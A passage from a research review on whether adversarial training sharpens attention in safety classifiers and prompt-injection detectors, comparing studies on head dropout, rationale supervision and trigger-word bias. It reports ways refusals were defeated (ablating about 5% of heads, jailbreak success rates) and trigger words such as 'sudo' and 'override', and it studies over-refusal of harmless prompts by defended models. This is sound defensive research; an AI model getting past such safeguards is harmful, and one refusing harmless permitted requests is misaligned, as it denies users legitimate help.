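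Elimadi tested circuits of fixed sizes, such as 512, 1,000 and 2,000 edges, and recorded the first that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness | Control | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Whether the robust model or the control has the simpler circuit depends on how much of the behavior the circuit has to reproduce. At 70%, the control needs fewer edges, and at 80% and 85% the two need the same number. At 95%, the control needs about half of the network's edges, while the robust model needs about 6%.

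The fourfold difference in edges at 90% faithfulness makes a small difference in faithfulness look large. With 1,000 edges, the control's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.87 and the robust model's has 0.91. The control's curve is almost flat after that, reaching 0.89 with 2,000 edges and 0.90 with 4,000. The robust model's curve is also uneven, dropping from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. The difference at 95% is harder to dismiss, because the control's circuit reaches only 0.91 even with 8,000 edges.

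The pattern also held across models. All four adversarial versions that passed the checks needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. These four share one control, so an unusual control would affect all four comparisons. In a new pair trained on different text, the adversarial model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while its control needed 4,000 and 8,000.

One interpretation is that adversarial training left the main mechanism about as large as before but removed many small contributions from elsewhere. This simplification would not require attention to become more concentrated, because a change in a feed-forward network can remove an edge from the circuit while every head keeps the same attention weights. It might also make a safety classifier easier to audit.

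### What "sharper" could mean

The third column of the results table gives the main change from the ordinary model or control, and the last column compares that change with the popular account.

| Study | Model and training | Main change | Sharper attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitada and Iyatomi | Recurrent, perturbed word vectors | Agreement with gradients 0.652 to 0.647 on SST, 0.788 to 0.838 on IMDB | Little sign of it |
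| Kitada and Iyatomi | Recurrent, perturbed attention scores | Agreement 0.652 to 0.852 on SST, 0.788 to 0.819 on IMDB | Yes, in heatmaps |
| Kitada and Iyatomi, follow-up | Recurrent, perturbed attention scores and unlabelled text | AUROC for human rationales 0.563 to 0.646 | Moved toward relevant words |
| *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* | GPT-2 Medium, second prefix adjusted during use | Last layer more even, trigger slightly lower in ranking | No |
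| Croce and Hein | DeiT-S, worst-case changes to pixels | Heads cover different parts of the object | More relevant, but not clearly narrower |
| Gao and colleagues | ViT-B/16, blur or noise | Entropy gap changed, sparse features hardly did | Unclear |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small, perturbed word vectors | 26% fewer active features, 1,000 edges instead of 4,000 at 90% faithfulness | Not measured |

The clearest support for the popular account that adversarial training sharpens attention comes from recurrent networks with only one attention layer, trained with perturbations applied directly to their attention scores. The even attention in GPT-2 contradicts this account, but that result comes from a few examples and from a defense that isn't adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduced the influence of dominant words in BERT also counts against it, although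 they measured gradients rather than attention. None of these comparisons measured attention in the case that matters most here, a transformer that classifies text and trains on perturbed word vectors.

The disagreement is partly about what "sharper" means. It can mean that each head attends to fewer tokens, that more of the attention falls on relevant tokens, that attention matches the gradients better, or that the classifier relies on a smaller part of the network. These changes can occur separately. In Croce and Hein's ordinary model, the heads attended to few tokens, but those tokens weren't the relevant ones. Attention can also match the gradients better just because the gradients changed.

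In a model with several heads, attention can be concentrated within each head but spread out when averaged over all of them. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports this in an image model trained with additional loss terms, not adversarial examples. The average attention entropy of a single head was lower than in the original model, but the entropy of the attention averaged over all heads was high. Each head focused on a small area, and together the heads covered much of the image.

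The same thing could happen in a safety classifier. Suppose four heads process the text "idiot, go away now" and give no weight to punctuation or special tokens. Before adversarial training, every head gives the four words weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Afterwards, each head puts 0.97 on a different word and 0.01 on each of the others.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of a single head (nats) | 1.28 | 0.17 |
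| Entropy of the averaged attention (nats) | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Average attention on "idiot" | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Every head has become much sharper, but the average attention across the heads is more evenly spread than before, and less of it goes to the insult. Whether this makes the classifier worse depends on which heads the verdict relies on. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's ablations suggest that a verdict can rely mainly on one head. If that is the head that now puts 0.97 of its attention on "idiot", the insult may have gained influence even though its average attention fell.

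## Whether training attention directly makes a classifier robust

Comparing a classifier before and after adversarial training can show that its attention and robustness changed together, but not that one caused the other. One way to test for causation is to train the classifier's attention heads to attend to harmful words, without adversarial examples. If attending to those words makes a classifier robust, this training should make it harder to fool.

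Researchers have trained attention in two ways. Some push it toward the words that people consider important, and have mostly measured the quality of explanations. Others try to stop a model from depending on a few words or attention heads, and have mostly worked on tasks other than detecting harm.

### Pulling a head toward the rationales

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, introduced Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). It takes the classification token's attention row from one BERT head, head 7 in layer 8, and compares it with the annotators' rationales. Write $a_i$ for the weight on token $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if at least half of the annotators marked the token and 0 otherwise. For a text of $N$ tokens, the training objective is

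$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - r_i)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attention training. The second term applies only to texts labelled offensive or hateful, so it does not constrain what the head attends to in harmless text.

The weights sum to 1, so they can't match a rationale of several tokens exactly. If the annotators marked $k$ tokens, and $M_R$ is the attention mass on them, the sum expands to

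$$\sum_i a_i^2 - 2M_R + k.$$

The loss falls as more attention lands on the marked tokens, but the first term grows when one token gets most of it. The loss is lowest when each of the $k$ marked tokens gets $1/k$ of the attention and every other token gets zero, so four marked tokens would get 0.25 each. SRA therefore trains the head to attend to the whole rationale rather than one word.

Eilertsen and colleagues trained classifiers on HateXplain with different values of $\alpha$. In the table, the overlap score counts a match when the head's top words and the rationale overlap by more than half. The last column gives the AUROC for telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mention identity groups.

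| $\alpha$ | F1 | Correlation of attention with rationales | Overlap score | Posts about identity groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | −0.084 | 0.019 | 0.717 |
| 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.573 | 0.477 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.649 | 0.572 | 0.716 |

Training attention directly changed it a lot but hardly changed the classifier's verdicts. F1 went up and down as $\alpha$ grew, and its standard deviation across five seeds was 0.010 at $\alpha = 10$, so most of the differences in F1 between values of $\alpha$ could be noise.

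The words that gained attention don't seem to affect the prediction more either. When Eilertsen and colleagues removed the words with the most attention, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.417 on average, compared with a published figure of 0.447 for BERT without attention training. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers come from different training runs and removing words leaves unnatural text, but it gives no sign that the classifier relies more on the words its head attends to.

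The control arm shows that most of SRA's fairness gain over the published BERT classifier comes from something other than the attention training. On a score for catching toxic posts that mention identity groups, SRA reached 0.835 and the published classifier 0.757, but the researchers' own classifier with $\alpha = 0$ already scored 0.817. On Brazilian Instagram comments, fairness may even have declined. The AUROC for comments about identity groups fell from 0.920 at $\alpha = 0.05$ to 0.869 at $\alpha = 20$, although the test set had only about 700 comments.

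A likely reason for the small effect on verdicts is that SRA constrains only one of the classifier's 144 heads. Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the training with each of the 12 heads in layer 8 and got overlap scores between 0.528 and 0.551, with F1 between 0.665 and 0.685. If any head can learn to highlight the rationale with almost no loss in performance, the rest of the network can presumably work much as before. In one harmless post containing a reclaimed slur, the trained head put 99% of its attention on the slur, but the classifier still labelled the post correctly, so the verdict didn't simply follow the head.

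Eilertsen and colleagues call SRA robust, meaning that the results don't depend much on the choice of layer, head or $\alpha$. They didn't attack the classifiers, so we can't tell from the study whether SRA makes them harder to fool.

The same is true of a later version that uses moral rationales, the words that led annotators to see a moral issue such as harm, cheating or betrayal. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) trained a Portuguese BERT model this way on the Brazilian comments. Accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.1%, which is six more correct answers on a test set of about 700. The overlap score rose from 0.761 to 0.836, and all three fairness scores fell slightly. Vargas and colleagues say moral rationales improve robustness but report no test under attack.

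### Hiding everything except the rationale

A stricter version of the experiment forces the verdict to depend on the chosen words. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of BERT models in which the first selects part of the text and the second gives the verdict from that selection alone. Some pairs learned to select text using only the correct answers, while others also trained on human rationales. The researchers then inserted a misleading sentence into each test text.

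One of their tasks was to check a claim against a passage. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the inserted sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", which is irrelevant but looks like evidence. Accuracy on this task was as follows:

| Model | Original text | With inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 90.7% | 77.9% |
| Reads everything, also trained on rationales | 91.9% | 77.1% |
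| Reads a selection | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| Reads a selection, trained on rationales | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Reads a selection, trained to skip random sentences | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Reads a selection, trained on rationales and to skip random sentences | 90.0% | 86.1% |

Reading only a selection of the text helped, but the 2.4 points of accuracy that human rationales added on the original text disappeared under attack. The same thing happened on two question-answering tasks, where models with and without rationales did about equally well once the misleading sentence was added.

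The selections explain why. When the misleading sentence came first, training on rationales raised the model's selection of the real evidence from 66% to 88% of texts, but also raised its selection of the misleading sentence from 56% to 88%. The model had learned to select text that looks like evidence, including the misleading sentence.

For the last two rows of the table, Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalized the model for selecting them. When the model also had rationales, it still found the evidence 89% of the time but now selected the misleading sentence only 30% of the time. The Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the task, so the model wasn't just memorizing the attack. On one of the question-answering tasks, though, the extra training barely reduced the attack's effect on performance when the model also had rationales.

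Selecting words can also make a classifier less robust. In hotel reviews rated for cleanliness, a model without human rationales selected "clean" or "dirty" 98.5% of the time when the attack inserted a sentence about a car. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3% under attack, while the accuracy of the model that read everything fell from 99.5% to 79.3%. A toxicity classifier that saw only words resembling insults could fail in the same way on text that quotes an insult to condemn it.

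These models checked facts, answered questions and rated reviews, so the results may not carry over to safety classifiers. Still, *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) similarly found that attacks made models select meaningless tokens instead of the words annotators had marked, even after training on human rationales. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021) reported fewer successful attacks, but its method combines rationales with adversarial training. It concludes that robustness improves rationales, which is the opposite of the causal direction considered here.

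The best evidence that focused attention improves robustness comes from image models. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) trained image models to have sparser attention, which formed compact blocks around objects. Their average error on corrupted images was 48.7, slightly lower than the 49.8 for adversarial training. But the corruptions were ordinary ones such as noise, not adversarial attacks.

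### Training with attention weights missing

The alternative is to make the classifier depend less on any particular part of its attention. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) did this for hate speech detection in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, adding a training term that rewards high attention entropy. They wanted to stop classifiers from overreacting to single words, especially names of identity groups, which cause false alarms.

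*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces S-Attend, which switches off a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the attention weights in every head while BERT trains. It requires no adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on logical reasoning and one on dialogues, using the best version of S-Attend for each. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training on word vectors.

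| Training | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, attacked | Dialogue, original | Dialogue, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8% | 0.8–2.0% | 64.7% | 3.8–19.3% |
| FreeLB | 50.4% | 49.6–50.2% | 65.1% | 55.1–56.2% |
| S-Attend | 52.8% | 51.2–51.4% | 64.4% | 53.7–54.6% |

The ranges cover two word-substitution attacks. On these numbers, S-Attend matches adversarial training with much less computation. But every defended model in the reasoning test scored within 2.4 points of its accuracy on the original questions, while the ordinary model scored far below guessing. We would expect this pattern if the attacks had targeted only the ordinary model, because attacks designed for one model often fail on others. Liong and colleagues say they used attacked test sets, but not whether they attacked each model separately. Testing a second ordinary BERT, trained with another seed, on the same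 test sets would show how much of the gain comes from the defenses.

Liong and colleagues also built an attack that leaves the text alone and switches off selected attention weights inside the network. No ordinary user could do this, but it tests how much a model depends on its attention. Switching off 1% of the weights in the chosen heads made the ordinary model fail on 98.9% of the dialogue questions and all of the reasoning questions it had answered correctly. For short movie reviews, the figure was only 27.4%. They suggest that sentiment depends on local keywords, so the model needs attention less. If that is right, a filter for explicit insults might also gain little from better attention, while a filter for implied threats might gain more.

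S-Attend gave little protection against this attack. At 1%, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of the dialogue questions and all of the reasoning questions. At 0.1%, S-Attend lowered the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 85.1% on dialogue and from 99.6% to 87.1% on reasoning. S-Attend's resistance to word substitutions therefore didn't come from attention that withstands a determined attacker.

### Spreading refusals over more heads

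Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD), from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, switches off whole heads during training. The experiments use chat models, where "safety" means refusing harmful requests, not labelling them.

The researchers first measured how concentrated refusal was in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction $r$, the difference between a model's average internal vectors on harmful and harmless requests. They then scored each head by how much of its output $o_h$ lay along that direction,

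$$s_h = \frac{|o_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

and switched off the highest-scoring heads. Harmful answers became much more common after the loss of a moderate number of heads. In one example, Llama 3 answered a request it had refused before once it lost 50 of its 1,024 heads, about 5%. Attacks that got past the models' refusals also reduced the combined scores of the top heads.

AHD then fine-tunes the model on its own responses to 256 harmful requests. Each head has a 50% chance of being off, and the outputs of the remaining heads are doubled to compensate. The model also trains on ordinary requests with all heads active, to protect its general abilities. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained with about half its heads off should be less affected by losing heads.

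The researchers tested four attacks on each of the four models. Before AHD, the share of harmful answers was between 38% and 100%. Afterwards, it was 4% or less in 14 of the 16 cases, and 8% and 21% in the other two. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound harmful changed by less than 2.5 points, so the models hadn't simply started refusing everything.

The experiment doesn't include a model with the same fine-tuning but no dropout. Ten passes over 256 harmful requests could improve refusals even with every head active, so we can't tell how much the spreading contributed. The researchers mention that dropout rates of 10% and 30% could damage general ability, but they give no attack results for those rates.

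AHD would be easy to try on a toxicity classifier. The Jigsaw classifiers in which Furniturewala and Zubiaga suppressed heads at run time are good candidates because their output depended so heavily on one head.

### Giving a word and its substitute the same importance

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, proposed feature-level adversarial training, or FLAT. It doesn't touch attention. Each word $w$ in the vocabulary gets a learned importance $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier multiplies the word's vector by it. When an attack replaces word $x_i$ with $x'_i$, training adds a penalty for any difference in importance:

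$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\left|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\right|.$$

The prediction loss covers both original and attacked texts. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.4, replacing one with the other adds $0.5\gamma$ to the loss. Another term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the importance of most words near 0.5, so that only a few stand out.

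The table shows BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack, and how consistently integrated gradients ranked the words of its input by importance before and after the attack. Consistency is Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / adversarial / FLAT | Consistency: ordinary / adversarial / FLAT |
|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 4.7% / 5.6% / 12.4% | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.44 |
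| Long movie reviews | 3.8% / 23.3% / 28.4% | 0.38 / 0.34 / 0.46 |
| News topics | 11.8% / 30.7% / 32.3% | 0.39 / 0.25 / 0.45 |
| Question types | 37.6% / 40.0% / 55.0% | 0.44 / 0.52 / 0.58 |

FLAT did better on both measures in every comparison. On news topics, ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled accuracy under attack but made the word rankings much less consistent. A classifier can evidently become more robust without relying on the same words before and after an attack.

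Chen and Ji also tested FLAT with parts removed, using a recurrent network trained on short movie reviews. Accuracy under attack was 17.8% with the full method, 10.0% without the consistency penalty, and 8.2% without the term that lets a few words stand out. Ordinary adversarial training gave 12.4%. Focusing on a few words therefore helped only when their synonyms counted equally.

The gains are smaller against attacks not used in training. On short reviews, BERT trained with FLAT on TextFooler examples beat ordinary adversarial training against all six new attacks, but by only 0.8 to 5.1 points. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) warns that a related method, which gives synonyms similar vectors, fails when attackers change spelling or whole sentences. FLAT also gives each word the same importance in every text, so later layers would have to distinguish a threatening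 use of "killed" from a harmless one.

### An experiment that would separate focus from spread

The two ideas predict different weaknesses. A classifier that focuses on the right words should resist distractors but fail when an attacker replaces a keyword. One that doesn't depend on a few words or heads should still work when a keyword is replaced, but may respond to distractors.

To test this, researchers could train five versions of a safety classifier from one checkpoint, using only ordinary text:

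| Version | Attention training | Distractors inserted | Keywords replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Focus | Toward rationales | Better | No better, perhaps worse |
| Placebo | Toward matched control words | No better | No better |
| Spread | Random heads switched off | Little change | Better |
| Both | Toward rationales, with random heads off | Better | Better |

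The last two columns give the predicted results if both ideas are right. The placebo tests whether any interference with attention helps, regardless of which words it favors. The focus loss should cover all the heads that ablation identifies as important, because the SRA results suggest that a classifier can bypass a single trained head. Before running any attacks, the researchers should also check that the rationale words gained influence and not just attention. They should then create new attacks against each version.

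A sixth version, trained with ordinary adversarial training, would provide a comparison. If this version becomes much more robust while the focus version gains nothing, attention to harmful words is probably not what makes adversarial training work. If the focus version gains about as much robustness against distractors, the popular account will have passed its hardest test so far.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest one more pair of classifiers to compare. Both would train on the same texts with random harmless sentences inserted, but only one would be penalized for attending to those sentences. The difference between the two would show whether the attention penalty adds anything beyond training on more distractors.

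## Telling robustness from reliance on trigger words

Attention to safety keywords can increase whether a classifier gets better or worse. A violence filter that gives threatening words more weight may be less affected by irrelevant text. But if it flags every text that contains a threatening word, it will also flag news reports, crime novels and complaints from victims.

To tell robustness from reliance on trigger words, researchers have to test four kinds of text separately. The invented figures below give the share of each kind that a violence filter flags before adversarial training and in two possible outcomes after it. In both outcomes, the keyword mass of the most important head rises from 0.15 to 0.30.

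| Kind of text | Before | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with keyword | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Harmless, with keyword | 20% | 22% | 60% |
| Harmful, without keyword | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Harmless, with matched control word | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both versions catch more harmful texts that contain a keyword. But an attacker who rewrites a threat without its keyword gets past the original classifier 40% of the time, version A 25% of the time and version B 55% of the time. Only version A has become more robust against this attack. Version B also flags three times as many harmless texts with keywords as before. The last row stays the same, so neither version has started to flag more text of every kind.

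Version B could still pass an ordinary evaluation, and most developers would consider it an improvement. Suppose 90% of the harmful test texts and 2% of the harmless ones contain a keyword. Version B then catches $0.9 \times 97\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 91.8\%$ of the harmful texts, up from 87.0%, while the false alarm rate rises only from 5.3% to 6.1%.

Real training can produce a similar trade-off. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested classifiers on MNLI sentence pairs with synonym swaps and antonym swaps. The antonym attack replaces one word with its antonym so that the correct label should change, and it succeeds if the classifier's prediction does not change. They compared A2T with SAFER, which swaps in random synonyms during training.

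| Model and training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms, but it also made the models more likely to miss a real change in meaning. A2T hardly had this side effect, so making a model more robust doesn't have to cause it. The researchers also tried a toxicity dataset but left it out, because adding toxic words succeeded almost every time and there was no trade-off to study.

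### Building the diagnostic set

A diagnostic set contains matched examples of all four kinds of text. For the keyword "kill", they might be:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful, with keyword | I will kill you when you get home |
| Harmless, with keyword | I will kill the process when you get home |
| Harmful, without keyword | You won't live long once you get home |
| Harmless, with matched control word | I will start the process when you get home |

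The second and fourth sentences differ only in the keyword, so any gap between their flag rates comes from that word. In the invented example, the gap is 15 points before training, 17 in version A and 55 in version B. The first two sentences share the keyword, so a classifier can separate them only by using the rest of the sentence.

Some developers already train on such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier trained on pairs that differ in intent but are as similar as possible in topic and wording. The classifier's training data include 1,260 pairs built around violent keywords. A diagnostic set needs pairs that the classifier hasn't trained on.

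Hate-speech researchers have written useful templates. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, includes both hateful and harmless swearing. It also includes a plea not to stand by while a group "are getting murdered", which is harmless despite the violent word. Another example says a group doesn't deserve to live like other people, which is hateful but contains no slur. Tests also need examples that quote hate speech. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), language models made the most errors on statements that oppose hate speech, such as one that calls anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot.

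Researchers should then vary the position of the important words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) did this by placing the harmful part of a prompt at different points in increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several safety classifiers that process text from left to right performed much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt. LLaDA-Guard, which can use the words on both sides of a token, stayed close to its best performance.

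The same researchers also revealed prompts 10% at a time and found that the left-to-right classifiers' scores often jumped when a suspicious fragment appeared. A jump can be reasonable, since "I will kill" is a good reason for suspicion, but a robust classifier should lower the score again when the next words are "the process".

The topics should vary too, and at least one should be missing from the training data. Researchers can then add the same distractors to all four kinds of text and calculate distractor influence for each.

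Two hundred texts of each kind, spread over several topics, are enough for this test. At that size, a flag rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 points, so version A's rise from 20% to 22% could be chance, but version B's rise to 60% couldn't. Using three positions, each with and without a distractor, turns the 800 texts into 4,800 inputs. If the added text is neutral, annotators need to label only the original 800.

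### Three biases in prompt-injection defenses

The most detailed evidence of trigger-word reliance comes from defenses against prompt injection. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of defense in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. Fine-tuned generators are language models trained to resist injected instructions while they answer users. Stand-alone detectors, the only safety classifiers of the two, label a prompt before a language model receives it.

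Training an injection detector on a fixed collection of attacks just teaches it its task, because attacks are its harmful class. Adversarial training would use inputs built to fool that detector. StruQ, one of the two generator defenses in the study, is a borderline case. It adds injected instructions to the training inputs and trains the model to answer the original request. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as adversarial training. The other defense, SecAlign, trains on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers.

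Li, Yu and colleagues describe three biases:

- Position bias means that a model rejects harmless text more often when it comes later in the prompt.
- Token trigger bias means that strings common in attacks make rejection more likely even in harmless text.
- Topic generalization bias means that a model does worse on harmless text about topics missing from the defense's training data.

One test for position bias put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt and counted a missing answer as a rejection. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with the StruQ defense rejected 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. This gap is partly expected, because the Llama prompts put the second question in a field for untrusted data, where the defense is supposed to ignore requests. But the Mistral prompts had no such field, and Mistral with SecAlign still rejected 1.1% of the first questions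 and 89.6% of the second. In a separate test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral answered at a steady rate across all five positions, while Mistral with StruQ answered far fewer of the questions after the first.

Stand-alone detectors can also depend on the injection's position. Chen, Li and colleagues trained some detectors on documents with injections only at the beginning, and others on documents with injections only at the end. Both groups became much worse at finding injections elsewhere.

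Li, Yu and colleagues designed a test for reliance on trigger words that would work equally well for other safety classifiers. They insert a trigger such as "sudo" or "override" into a harmless prompt, and make a control version by inserting a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech instead. If the classifier relies on triggers, only the trigger should raise the rejection rate.

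They report that a single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50% and that the control words didn't, but they give no figures for the controls. Their figures compare ordinary harmless prompts with 113 other harmless prompts that contain three trigger words each. They also tested those 113 prompts with the trigger words removed. The table shows how often five stand-alone detectors flagged prompts in each set.

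| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The headline figure of 50% comes from LakeraGuard, whose false alarm rate rose by 49 points. But removing the trigger words lowered the rate by only 11 points, so most of the rise probably comes from something else about these prompts, such as their topic or style. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case of trigger bias, because removing the words reversed 30 points of its 40-point rise. The test is imperfect, since deleting words can leave broken sentences that look suspicious for other reasons.

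The effect on fine-tuned generators was much smaller. The researchers asked these models whether each of the 113 prompts was an injection. Undefended Llama 3 wrongly flagged 7.1%, compared with 12.4% for the StruQ version and 15.9% for the SecAlign version. Mistral wrongly flagged 2.7% without a defense, 15.0% with StruQ and 0% with SecAlign. The 50% figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as an effect of defense fine-tuning.

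The evidence for topic bias is weaker. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ, but the study has no comparison with familiar topics, so a general loss of ability could explain the drop. Chen, Li and colleagues offer better evidence. A DeBERTa detector trained on documents from one question-answering dataset flagged none of the harmless documents from that dataset but 12.4% of those from another. When the training and test datasets were swapped, false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The researchers suggest that the second dataset's less fluent text caused more false alarms. If so, the bias concerns writing style as much as topic.

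*The Autonomy Tax* found a pattern much like version B in fine-tuned generators. Undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7% of 289 difficult attacks and none of 61 harmless technical texts. With StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless texts. With SecAlign, the figures were 26.7% and 24.6%. These defenses mainly target injections, but many of the attacks were disguised harmful requests, such as asking for exploits supposedly for use in a novel. Meta's own version of SecAlign, tested on different prompts, showed no rise in false refusals.

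### Over-defense and InjecGuard

Over-defense means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack or contains a trigger word. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set for over-defense called NotInject, the source of the 113 prompts above. They listed candidate trigger words by comparing how words rank by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then used a language model and three people with security expertise to remove irrelevant ones. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

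ProtectAIv2 correctly passed 76% of the prompts with one trigger word, 48% of those with two and 46% of those with three. This suggests that more trigger words cause more false positives, but the mix of topics also changed, with technical questions rising from 16 of the 113 one-word prompts to 41 of the 113 three-word prompts. LakeraGuard flagged 20% of the three-word prompts in this study and 58.5% in the later one, so the commercial product or its settings may have changed between the two studies.

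Li and Liu also trained a detector, InjecGuard, with a method for reducing over-defense:

1. Train a DeBERTa classifier on ordinary prompts and attacks.
2. Run every token in its vocabulary through the classifier by itself. A single token can't contain an injection, so any token that the classifier flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts that each contain one to three of the flagged tokens.
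4. Add these texts to the training data and train the classifier again from scratch.

This is close to adversarial training on harmless text, because the classifier's errors determine which words the new texts contain. But Li and Liu didn't select the texts by whether they fooled the classifier. The table shows accuracy with different numbers of added texts.

| Added texts | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless text | Attacks |
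|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% |

Adding up to 1,000 texts reduced over-defense without any loss in attack detection. Adding another 1,000 raised the score on harmless text with trigger words by 5 points but lowered the score on attacks by 6. Restarting training also helped, as fine-tuning the existing classifier on the new data reached only 68.1% on NotInject. These results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because Li and Liu chose 1,000 texts by comparing results on these same tests. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the added texts and NotInject from the same instructions, so the classifier may partly have learned that model's style.

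For a toxicity filter, researchers would have to limit the vocabulary check to words that are harmful only in context, such as "kill". A slur can be toxic by itself, so flagging it isn't necessarily a bias.

Li and Liu illustrate the result with attention weights for the sentence "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" ProtectAIv2 puts very high attention on "ignore" and classifies the sentence as an injection. InjecGuard spreads its attention over the sentence and correctly classifies it as harmless. If this were typical, the better detector would attend less to the trigger word, contrary to the popular account of adversarial training.

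But the picture compares InjecGuard with ProtectAIv2, another developer's detector trained on different data, and uses only one sentence, so it doesn't show what the retraining changed. To find that out, researchers would need to compare each attention head in InjecGuard trained with and without the 1,000 texts, on many harmless prompts and attacks.

### CAPTURE and PIDS-Bench

Newer tests cast doubt on whether adding harmless texts with trigger words solves over-defense. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed attacks and harmless trigger phrases in realistic requests to assistants for shopping, travel, movies, stocks, COVID and Python programming. ProtectAIv2 flagged between 27% and 82% of the harmless requests, depending on the assistant, and missed between 15% and 31% of the attacks.

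They then trained three detectors, each on data for one assistant. Each detector flagged at most 2.1% of its assistant's harmless test requests and missed at most 0.2% of the attacks on it. But GPT-4o helped write both the training and test data, so they probably share a style. On NotInject, the new method scored 79.0%, below InjecGuard's 87.3%.

Some of CAPTURE's results for older detectors look wrong. For five of the six assistants, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks. Reversing its two labels would make it nearly perfect, so it seems more likely that the evaluation swapped the labels than that the detector really failed. The same mistake could explain why FMOPS never flagged anything in CAPTURE, although in Li and Liu's tests it flagged about 94% of both the attacks and the harmless prompts with trigger words.

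In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether training on harmless lookalikes also helps with text from other sources. They trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect injections. DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. They then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data and measured false alarms on two sets of similar prompts, 600 written for the benchmark and 872 from public collections.

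| Detector and test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
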